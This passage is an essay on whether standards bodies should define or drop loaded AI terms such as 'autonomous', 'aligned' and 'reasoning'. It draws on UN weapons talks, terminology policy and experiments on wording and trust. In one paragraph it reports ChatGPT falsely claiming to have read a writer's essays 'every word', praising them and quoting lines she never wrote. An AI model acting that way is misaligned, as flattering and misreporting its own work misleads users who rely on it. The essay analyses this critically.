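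In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), one speaker argued that even a provisional definition would help, because people would at least know what the government currently thought instead of having to guess. Earl Attlee was less concerned about the lack of a definition, and said that one might exclude developments nobody had anticipated. That is a fair worry about any definition that depends on a particular technology or level of intelligence, but it applies less to one that depends on what the person in charge still has to do.

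### The American and UN wordings

The Pentagon kept the word "autonomous" and defined it. Under its Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2024) stresses that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on the technology's sophistication. The directive also defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) notes, so a weapon supervised only by another machine would still count as autonomous.

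The UN talks have moved in the same direction. They take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The provisional wording in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In September 2026 the group adopted a revised version as paragraph 25 of its report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines that version phrase by phrase.

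| Wording | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the tank-hunting weapon qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, criticised in 2018 | It understands higher-level intent and direction | No |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
| UN draft, December 2025 | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening | Yes |
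| UN text, September 2026 | Weapons and technology "operating together" are capable of doing the same, in a way that results in loss of life, without intervention by the human operating them | Yes |

Before delegates adopted the final wording, the chair of the UN group told them that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for, according to an unofficial, machine-made UN transcript. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The chair said the wording also covers a weapon whose users choose only a class of targets in advance and let the system decide which objects within that class to attack. The chair distinguished this from a case in which the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation.

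Small changes in wording can greatly change which weapons a definition covers. The American definition has two verbs, "select" and "engage", and the UN text adds "identify". Each extra verb is another condition that a weapon has to meet, and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded concerns that adding "identify" would narrow the scope. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute pointed out that an earlier draft would not have covered AI decision-support systems, which help people choose targets but leave the attack to them. Some participants think these systems raise similar dangers. A definition based on the operator's role excludes them, however much the operator relies on the software.

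The text may also cover too much. The older phrase "functionally integrated" suggested that a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. The chair thought the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same, but EJIL: Talk! doubts that it is as strict. Read literally, the new text might make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon because it can feed data to one, and states might then have to conduct a legal review of the sensor.

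These faults are much less serious than the British one because people can argue about them by referring to real equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called paragraph 25 a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the group's text, although the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

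States could agree on the wording without agreeing on what to do with it. Turkey was ready to accept the text as a "technical reference" but opposed any move from there to a binding treaty. If states later read paragraph 25 in different ways, their agreement could turn into the merely verbal kind that Chalmers describes. For now, the text has given them a common starting point. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on these weapons, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant.

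### Setting the threshold by the risk

People who favour definitions can reply that the British ministry put its threshold in the wrong place. Many critics of autonomous weapons fear that a machine rather than a person will choose whom to kill. A missile that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier does the same harm whether or not it understands its commander's intent, so dangerous weapons can be identified by who or what selects the target, but not by whether the weapon understands. Tsagas describes this as the functional approach. It can cover too much, since unarmed devices may share the same functions, but it does not depend on any particular stage of technology and usually attracts broad agreement.

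The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons broadly, then exempts some of them from its approval requirements. As Scharre explains, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. One exemption covers systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and that they target equipment and not people. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemptions to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and it could do so while still classing those weapons as autonomous.

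Such a definition still needs updating. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions as it puts more AI into weapons. The exemptions need watching too, because officials can use them to make a rule almost as ineffective as the British ministry did with its definition. Exemptions are at least easier to see, since somebody has to write down which weapons are exempt.

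The same approach would give different thresholds for different AI products. If the fear is that a doctor will treat a model's intermediate tokens as a record of how it reached a diagnosis, a useful definition of "reasoning" would have to cover the link between the tokens and the answer, and high exam scores would be irrelevant. The scores might be the right measure for a company that only wants a model to solve engineering problems. The committee behind a general vocabulary such as ISO/IEC 22989 can't know which risk a reader faces, but it could define the broad concept and leave the thresholds to committees that write standards for medicine, vehicles or weapons. Even that may not be enough for "aligned", because two hospitals can fear different failures from the same model. Each would need a claim that names the failure the model was tested for.

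## The case for leaving the words to usage

A committee can also leave a word out of its vocabulary and let researchers, companies and customers use it as they see fit. Supporters of this approach argue that the field is still working out what "aligned" and "reasoning" should mean, so a committee that defines them too early will either put a mistake into an official text or write a definition that nobody follows.

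Committees do fix mistakes, as with the word "risk". *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces the problem to SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee behind the main AI vocabulary. SC 42's standards treated risk as something an organisation faces, which could include a risk to its profits. When a European committee began writing standards for the AI Act, its members realised that a company could use this definition to weigh people's rights against its own profits. An expert who worked on both committees told the group that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition before then.

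SC 42 may be about to make a smaller mistake. Its draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines a token as a unit of content that a model "treats as semantically meaningful". But language models' tokens are often fragments of words, as Stone and Stojnić point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), and many fragments mean nothing by themselves.

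The first example partly supports the case for definitions. The Europeans found the fault because SC 42 had written its definition down, and they were free to depart from it. If everyone had kept saying "risk" without defining it, the disagreement might have stayed hidden for longer.

### Disputes that no committee can end

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art, democracy and social justice "essentially contested". People who use them properly will go on disagreeing about their proper use, and neither evidence nor logic will end the argument. A chemist, for example, can settle whether a picture was painted in oils but not whether it is a work of art. Gallie used "essentially" because the disagreement is about the core of the concept and not only about borderline cases. If "aligned", "autonomous" or "reasoning" is such a concept, a committee that defines it takes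 a side in the dispute without settling it.

Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept. The AI words meet some of them more clearly than others.

| Gallie's condition | "Aligned" | "Autonomous" | "Reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Yes | Sometimes: it is praise in a robot brochure and a worry in arms talks | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
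| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New circumstances can change the concept in unforeseen ways | Yes | Yes, though less if the definition depends on the operator's role | Yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Researchers do, but many customers don't | Yes, among specialists | Yes, among specialists |
| All sides look back to an exemplar they admire | No | No | Partly: human reasoning |
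| Competition between the sides helps to carry on the exemplar's achievement | No, without an exemplar | No, without an exemplar | Possibly |

Stone and Stojnić quote an influential 2022 account in which researchers wanted an aligned model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller would be dangerous. A developer who puts helpfulness first will want the model to answer, and one who puts harmlessness first may want it to refuse. Each can call its own model aligned, and testing the models won't show which developer ranked the aims correctly.

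But Gallie also required that rival users of a term all claim to follow a shared exemplar, as rival churches claim to follow the early Christians. No AI system is such an exemplar for "aligned". Without one, people may just be using the same word for several concepts instead of arguing about one. A committee can deal with that by giving each concept its own name, as Chalmers suggests.

The case that "autonomous" is essentially contested is weaker. Engineers often use the word without praise or blame, and the UN text on autonomous weapons shows that negotiators can narrow the dispute over its meaning. Much of the dispute over "reasoning" is about facts, such as whether a model's intermediate tokens affect its answer. Experiments can help to answer such questions, so this part of the dispute does not make the word essentially contested.

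Even where Gallie's description fits, a committee need not stay silent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a concept from a particular conception of it. Parents who tell their children to be fair appeal to the concept and let the children work out what it requires, while parents who set a rule for sharing a cake impose one conception of fairness. A committee could publish one conception of alignment under its own label, as long as it did not claim to have settled the concept. Gallie therefore gives a better argument against an unqualified definition of "aligned" than against any definition at all.

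### Prescribing terms or describing them

ISO's ideal of one name for each concept owes much to Eugen Wüster, an Austrian engineer who in 1931 published a study of language standardisation in technology. Wüster wanted a word to mean the same thing to engineers in different countries.

From the 1990s, several linguists objected that specialists don't talk like this, often for good reason. François Gaudin helped develop socioterminology, which *De la terminologie à la socioterminologie* defines as the study of how terms circulate in society and how people make them their own. Rita Temmerman examined writing in the life sciences and found that many of its concepts had no sharp boundaries, and that synonyms and shifting meanings often helped scientists think about something new. Maria Teresa Cabré argued that terms are part of ordinary language and take on a special meaning in particular settings,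 so terminologists have to study how experts communicate.

The history of the word "gene" supports leaving the words to usage. Biologists used it for more than forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and a committee defining it by its physical make-up in 1920 would probably have got it wrong. "Reasoning" may be at a similar stage. But AI systems, unlike genes in 1920, are already being sold. Researchers can work with a vague word for decades, while a buyer needs to know this year what a supplier has promised.

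The two schools also have different jobs. A descriptive terminologist could collect several thousand uses of "reasoning" from papers, manuals and advertisements and sort them by meaning. A committee could learn from this how established each use is, which ISO's rules already require it to consider, but not which use belongs in a safety requirement.

### What happened to official French terms

The claim that people ignore official words can be tested, because France and Quebec have spent decades proposing French replacements for English technical terms. Quebec's language office grades words somewhat as ISO does. Its online term bank marks accepted terms in green, terms accepted only in some contexts in yellow, and rejected terms in red.

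France requires only the state's own services to use the official terms. Quebec tried incentives in 1969 and found that companies took only what suited them. In 1977 it required firms with 50 or more employees to run programmes for adopting French.

Saint (2013), in *L'impact sur l'usage des recommandations officielles de la France et du Québec*, studied the names of 15 concepts related to computer peripherals, such as the mouse and the touch screen. Term banks and dictionaries listed 156 French and English names for them. The official bodies of France and Quebec had chosen different names for six of the 15. For "plug-and-play", France recommended *prêt à l'emploi* and Quebec *prêt à tourner*. Quebec's office declined to adopt *cybercaméra*, France's official word for a webcam, because it suggested a virtual camera in cyberspace.

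Saint then looked for all these names on the French and French-Canadian websites of seven multinational companies, including Apple, Dell and Microsoft. Quebec's official terms were widely established there. But some official terms had not caught on in either place, and the prevailing term in Quebec was sometimes another French word.

So companies sometimes use official terms, but the study doesn't show how much the officials influenced them. Saint had about 14,000 words of text from each place, all collected within a few days in May 2013, and acknowledged that tracing the uptake of a term requires texts from different dates. The language office may have persuaded companies to use a word, or may have approved one they already used.

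Quebec also had advantages that SC 42 lacks, including a law and many citizens who wanted to protect their language. Even there, officials have had trouble keeping up. Leblanc and Bilodeau (2009), in *Discours épiterminologique*, described language planners as overwhelmed by the pace of information technology, with very few ways to measure whether people accept their terms. It is also easier to agree on *souris* as the name for a computer mouse than to agree on a replacement for "reasoning", because naming a mouse doesn't require a view on whether machines think.

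The Quebec government has since published a list of AI terms. According to tdhock's *french ai*, it includes *complaisance* for sycophancy, some chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear. The officials who chose the French word kept the English word's comparison with a human failing.

### What if the words are literally true?

Some philosophers think the ordinary use of "reasoning" is right, though critics think it is wrong or at least claims more than the evidence supports. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans. They leave consciousness aside, partly because they find the topic too hard and partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

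Their argument begins with a simple observation. If somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. Cappelen and Dever then add a series of links between mental abilities:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and believes what it knows.
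3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals.
4. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

They don't insist that these links hold by definition. They claim only that each step is reasonable unless there is strong evidence against it.

Cappelen and Dever reject the objection that people speak loosely when they say that ChatGPT "understands". Their test is whether speakers take a claim back when questioned. Someone who says that the fridge is angry will take it back if a friend asks whether fridges can really get angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT found the error in a program will stand by it, and may point to the line where the error was. People also use the same verb for both when they say that Simon and ChatGPT answered a question, and nobody supposes that Simon answered it only in a loose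 sense. Chatbots make strange mistakes, but Cappelen and Dever point out that children and adults do too, and still have minds.

If models do reason, a ban on "reasoning" would mislead people. A hospital that reads in a standard that a model only continues text may not expect it to make plans, and may let it into systems it should not be able to access. "Continues text" would also be a poor description of a model that can solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The committee would be voting on a question that still divides experts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some credit the models with human-like capacities while others see shallow pattern matching. Biologists have extended the word "cognition" to bees, octopuses and even slime moulds (*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, 2025) without waiting for a standards body to approve.

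The opening observation is the weak point. Stone and Stojnić describe a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays warmly, though it had not retrieved any of them. When Guinzburg asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written.

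Until then, Guinzburg could have sincerely told a friend that ChatGPT had read the essays, and stood by it when challenged. The test therefore shows that people mean what they say about chatbots, but not that they are right. This should worry a committee more than loose talk, because a false description does more harm when people take it literally. Cappelen and Dever could answer that a student who bluffs about an unread book has a mind too. But telling a customer that a system has a mind doesn't help them find out whether it has read a document.

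Stone and Stojnić take a position between the two camps, agreeing that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings and can be true or false, but denying that this requires a mind. Suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind a child about a school test, but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The message is still meaningful, and the nurse who tests a patient at four has followed it, although the doctor didn't intend that. Stone and Stojnić also complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a chatbot's intentions to communicate would consist of.

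They are just as impatient with people who avoid ordinary words and say only that users interpret a chatbot's text as meaningful. They call such phrasing "cumbersome" and think critics need the ordinary words to say what went wrong. "False", for example, is the right word for ChatGPT's claim to have read the essays. Their view supports judging each word separately. A chatbot's sentence can be literally false even if the chatbot has never literally read anything, and whether it reasons is another question.

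### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already tried, on a small scale, to replace an AI term. People say a model "hallucinates" when it presents invented material as fact, as ChatGPT did with Guinzburg's lines. In its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, NIST preferred "confabulation" and treated "hallucination" as a colloquial name.

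Doctors use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive anyone. The word fits chatbots somewhat better than "hallucination", which means a false perception, because a chatbot that invents a quotation has not misperceived anything. But both words name symptoms of human illness, so NIST's switch to "confabulation" hardly removed the comparison with a human mind.

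SC 42 did not follow NIST in its 2025 draft, even though the American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. The draft adds 17 entries to the vocabulary, including "prompt" and "large language model", but none for "hallucination" or "confabulation". In the explanatory text, the committee writes that retrieving documents for a model helps to "mitigate hallucinations". Cappelen and Dever also use "hallucination", and Stone and Stojnić describe it as the name the AI literature has settled on.

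A few texts can't show whether NIST changed anyone's habits. That would require comparing how often researchers and journalists used each word before and after the profile appeared. Still, the people who drafted an international AI vocabulary kept the popular word, and they are among those most likely to notice an official preference.

The draft also shows a drawback of leaving words to usage. SC 42 needed a name for this kind of error and used the common one without saying what it covers. A reader can't tell whether it counts as a hallucination when a model copies a wrong date from a document someone gave it. A company that promised to reduce hallucinations could count such errors or leave them out, whichever made its product look better.

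### Who would decide

Another reason to leave the words alone is distrust of the people on standards committees. The standards for the EU's AI Act come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21, which does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other sites and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 55% represented corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24 people), 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% came from civil society.

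Industry also had more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, which send delegates to JTC 21. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join several national committees, and one expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice much the same opinion in a meeting, then realising they all had the same line manager.

These figures are rough. The group relied largely on what people wrote about themselves online and could not confirm every name, while the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. A headcount is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee thought that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the standards.

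In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepts that industry has a majority, but considers this natural for highly technical standards and says that civil society clearly has more experts here than it has had for other safety rules. It also describes transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, without belonging to the national standards body. However, commenting doesn't give them a vote, and the trade unions' own representatives on JTC 21 don't have one either.

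SC 42, which would decide what goes into the main vocabulary, has 48 participating members, according to the International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. These are national standards bodies, so no company votes in its own name. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources nevertheless said that large technology firms dominated SC 42 even more than they dominated JTC 21, and that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it.

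If a standard defined "reasoning", companies that sell "reasoning models" would help to write the definition. They would have little reason to reject the word and good reason to prefer a definition that their products already meet. This is a strong argument for reading such a definition with suspicion, but a weaker one for leaving the word to usage. The same companies also shape usage through their product names and advertisements, which don't go out for public comment as a draft standard does.

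## Do the words mislead people?

People who want to deprecate words like "reasoning" assume that these words change what customers believe about a product, how much they trust it or how they use it. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a driver may believe that a car can steer itself and still keep both hands on the wheel. To isolate the effect of a word, researchers describe the same system in different words to different people and compare their responses.

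### What people believe

The clearest result concerns the names of driver-assistance systems. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Each driver answered questions about two of five product names, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). All five systems could steer and control speed at the same time, but needed the driver to keep watching the road. The interviewers gave the names but not the makes of car.

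Drivers in a survey were more likely to think each risky behaviour was safe with "Autopilot", the name Tesla uses, than with any other system name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or lower for "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist". Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

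This is good evidence that a name can mislead, because anyone who thought a nap was safe was wrong. But "Autopilot", which has since figured in legal action over Tesla's marketing, was already famous, and few of the drivers had used such a system. Some may therefore have answered from news stories about Tesla and not from the word itself. Drivers also learned little from the names about how the systems differed. Super Cruise was the only system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel without a warning, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead, yet at most a third of drivers thought hands-free driving was safe with it.

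Engineers' terms can mislead too. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, an online sample of drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is). For several terms, the ratings did not match the technical definition. A committee that replaced "autonomous" would therefore have to test the replacement.

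Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten names for systems that make or support decisions. Each of 397 people, mostly in the UK, saw one name and no other description. The choice of name explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how capable and 14% in how human-like. A system called "artificial intelligence" seemed more capable than one called an "algorithm", and more human-like than systems with most of the other names. But when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 specific tasks, such as reading X-rays, the name made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have led people to treat every name as simply "not a human". Or a name may create a vague impression that fades once people think about a specific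 task.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports pilot studies with 374 American adults, in which people associated "autonomy" with free will, self-control, independence and changing one's own goals. Engineers mean far less when they call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous, namely that nobody steers it.

Pauketat's team then ran four experiments with 2,702 people. In the first, 254 people read about an invented assistant called Corion, which either could or could not switch itself on and set its own goals. Those who read about the autonomous Corion rated its mental capacities about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale. They also saw AI in general as slightly more harmful, but were no more likely to support bans on advanced AI. However, the two groups read about different abilities, so the experiment did not isolate the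 effect of the wording. In the fourth experiment, with 1,451 people, the researchers removed the explicit labels but kept the descriptions, and autonomy had much the same effects. Deprecating "autonomous" would probably change little if the surrounding text still described a machine that sets its own goals.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of words alone. The researchers edited published articles into two versions, one using human-like language for AI and the other using neutral language. For example, one version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans each read seven or eight pages in one of the two styles, about either language models or recommendation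 systems. Before and after reading, they answered questions about AI, covering responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of doctors and teachers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

The researchers used Bayes factors to distinguish evidence that wording made no difference from a lack of evidence either way. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on one. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five and weakly favoured an effect on one.

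Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a text could change readers' opinions in a single sitting. But none of the 13 measures recorded whether people believed that language models think. A reader could have taken "think" literally and still given the same answer about who is responsible when a chatbot gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong.

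In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues had 470 people watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated how far the models had 40 mental capacities, including intentions, memory and the ability to reason. On a seven-point scale, the average was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the others. The effect appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people. But the videos made different claims about language models, so the result can't be attributed to any single word.

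Names and descriptions can therefore change people's beliefs, but the new beliefs may not be false. It is much easier to check a belief about a car with known limits than one about a chatbot's intentions, and only the driving studies come close to showing that a name misled people.

### How far people trust the system

The American think tank Brookings argues in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) that human-like framing and design can increase users' reliance on AI and make them trust it too much. This claim combines the effects of framing and design, and a chatbot that talks like a friend may win people's trust even if its maker describes it in dry terms. The experiments on wording alone give the claim little support.

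Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people which of two invented products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, they would trust more. They wrote short descriptions of eight such pairs, with one product in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms, and chose at random which product got which style. People picked the product described in human-like terms in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%, and chance could easily explain the difference from an even split. The result was also 51% when the researchers asked which product would give its users better output.

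In two studies, people's choices seem to have depended more on the product than on whether it was described with words such as "know". In the first study, people thinking of their own use chose products described as knowing, believing or deciding things 56.5% of the time. When the researchers then gave this wording to different products, the figure fell to 49.8%. The products that had done well the first time, recommendation systems and personal assistants, did well again with a different kind of human-like wording.

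This null result deserves extra weight because Inie, Zukerman and Bender, three of the paper's four authors, had little reason to hope for it. They have since proposed replacing human-like terms with more accurate ones. Still, participants had to choose one product from each pair, so their choices can't show whether they trusted either product too much. Several explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

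Impressive words can even reduce trust. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments in which people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned AI. The lead author, Mesut Cicek, attributed this to lower emotional trust.

Langer and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment, in which 622 people read about a human manager or a system either assigning maintenance work or evaluating staff. They trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence", although the name did not affect their ratings of procedural justice. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating staff and the least favourable for assigning work,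 so a committee can't assume that a technical term is neutral.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Langer and colleagues partly repeated a study by Lee, which had found no significant difference in trust between an "algorithm" and a human manager assigning work. Langer and colleagues used the same word for the same task and found that people trusted the algorithm significantly less than the manager. If results can differ this much when the word stays the same, a single difference between two words is weak evidence that the wording caused it.

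*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) is the closest study to a test of "aligned". In it, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then evaluated three driving scenarios. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, the choice of word had no overall effect on people's judgments. But both words are flattering, so the study can't show how either compares with a neutral description. A test of "aligned" would need a version that reported the same facts without a flattering adjective.

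### What people do

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a driving experiment in the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). Researchers trained 90 drivers to use the same driver-assistance system under one of two invented names. Half were taught to use "AutonoDrive", and their training emphasised the system's capabilities and the driver's convenience. The other half were taught to use "DriveAssist", and their training emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. All of them then drove the same kind of car for about 31 miles on a highway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

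The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. At the road's 60 mph speed limit, a car travels about 134 metres in five seconds. The slow responses are more worrying than the hands-off driving, because the system, Super Cruise, did not require hands on the wheel.

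Since the names were new, a famous brand couldn't have influenced the drivers. The experiment shows that a flattering description can affect how people drive. But the researchers changed the name and the emphasis of the training together, so we can't tell how much the name "AutonoDrive" contributed, or whether it would have had an effect by itself.

With language models, presentation has so far changed beliefs more than behaviour. In their second study, Chen and colleagues had people answer factual questions with help from an invented AI system. People gave the same answer as the system between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had watched, and the differences were not significant. In the one exception, the system's explanation contradicted its answer, and people who had seen language models presented as machines gave that answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.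 The machine video may have made them more alert to contradictions, but this is one result among many and needs to be replicated.

Studies of "reasoning" have mostly tested the effect of showing people a model's reasoning text, not the effect of the word itself. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people made decisions with an AI system that sometimes showed its reasoning. In a phase where they knew the system lacked a crucial piece of information, they agreed with it 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3% when it showed a brief version and 81.7% when it showed a long one. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people asked a chatbot for help and saw different kinds of "thinking". Emotionally supportive thinking made the chatbot seem warm, and thinking that displayed expertise made it seem competent and trustworthy. When it showed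 no thinking, it seemed less interested in them.

These results matter to a committee because intermediate tokens evidently influence people, but the tokens would probably influence people under another name too. To test the effect of the word "reasoning", researchers would have to show everyone the same tokens and change only the heading, for example from "reasoning" to "intermediate tokens". None of the experiments described here did that, and none tested "aligned" or "agent" as a label.

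### Does a definition or warning help?

A committee that keeps a loaded term can put a definition or a warning beside it, as ISO/IEC 22989 does with "knowledge". The AAA Foundation's experiment suggests this may not be enough. All the training materials stated that the system could not detect certain hazards, such as a construction worker standing in the road. People who had learned about "AutonoDrive" were still significantly more likely to believe it could. Many of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive, and some grew. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", but some owners still took their hands off the wheel.

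Warnings about chatbots have had modest effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A basic label identifying it as AI did not significantly change their opinion of it. Warnings about its sycophancy or the effects of sycophancy reduced trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18, all below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. The warnings had little effect on how far its advice swayed people.

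Neither experiment tested a definition in a standard. A flattering chatbot keeps influencing its user after the warning, unlike a word on a page, and an engineer may look up a definition that a driver would skip. Still, the results suggest that a general disclaimer, like the basic AI label, may do nothing, so a note under "aligned" should name a particular false conclusion, such as that the model will behave equally well outside its tests. The drivers' mistakes about hazards suggest that even a specific note should not be the only safeguard.

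### The people who read standards

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, and many came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Chen and colleagues excluded people with specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. The engineers, auditors and officials who read standards have more time and technical knowledge than someone reading an 80-word product description, and they usually have test results in front of them.

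Technical knowledge may protect auditors from being misled, but the evidence is thin. Inie and colleagues found that computer knowledge made no significant difference to people's preference for human-like descriptions. Langer and colleagues found that people who liked engaging with technology were less inclined to see systems as human-like, but rated the systems as more capable. Neither result shows how a professional auditor would read "aligned" in a compliance file. Even if auditors are misled less often than drivers, their mistakes may do more harm, because one auditor can approve a system that thousands of people will use.

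The experiments were also short. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure to human-like language might gradually change people's views, and that effects too small for their study to detect could matter across a large population. Repetition could also have the opposite effect if people learn to treat "reasoning" as a product category and stop thinking about its everyday meaning. An hour-long study can't show which is more likely.

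### Testing the wording of a standard

Researchers could test a standard's wording on the people who will use it by asking auditors, engineers and procurement officials to each review a file on a hospital chatbot. The files would differ only in the summary at the front. Each would contain the same test report, including the number of conversations, the number that met the specification and the situations nobody tested.

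| Version | Wording of the summary |
|---|---|
| Bare word | "The model is aligned." |
| Word with a definition | The same sentence, with an entry defining "aligned" as meeting a named specification on named tests |
| Word with a warning | The same sentence, with a note that the tests do not show how the model will behave in other situations |
| Qualified claim | "The model met this specification in 970 of 1,000 test conversations." |

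The reviewers would first say what the tests had established, and the researchers could mark their answers right or wrong. The reviewers would then rate their trust in the model and decide whether to approve it for a ward that the tests had not covered, ask for more evidence or reject it. Some reviewers should get a file with broader tests. If they were no more likely than the others to approve the model, they were probably not reading closely enough for the experiment to measure the effect of wording.

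Recruiting enough reviewers would be hard. Suppose 40% approved the model after reading the bare word and 30% after reading the qualified claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 for all four versions. They could use fewer if each reviewer judged several files about different products, with the wording varied at random.

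A committee should decide before the study which results would change its mind. If more reviewers approved the untested use when they read the bare word, and the definition removed the difference, the committee could keep the word and define it. If the difference remained despite the definition and the warning, but disappeared with the qualified claim, the committee would have a good reason to deprecate "aligned" as a description of a product. If reviewers made the same decisions with all four versions, and the study was large enough to detect a difference that mattered, the committee would need some other reason to reject the word.

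## What happened to prescribed words in medicine

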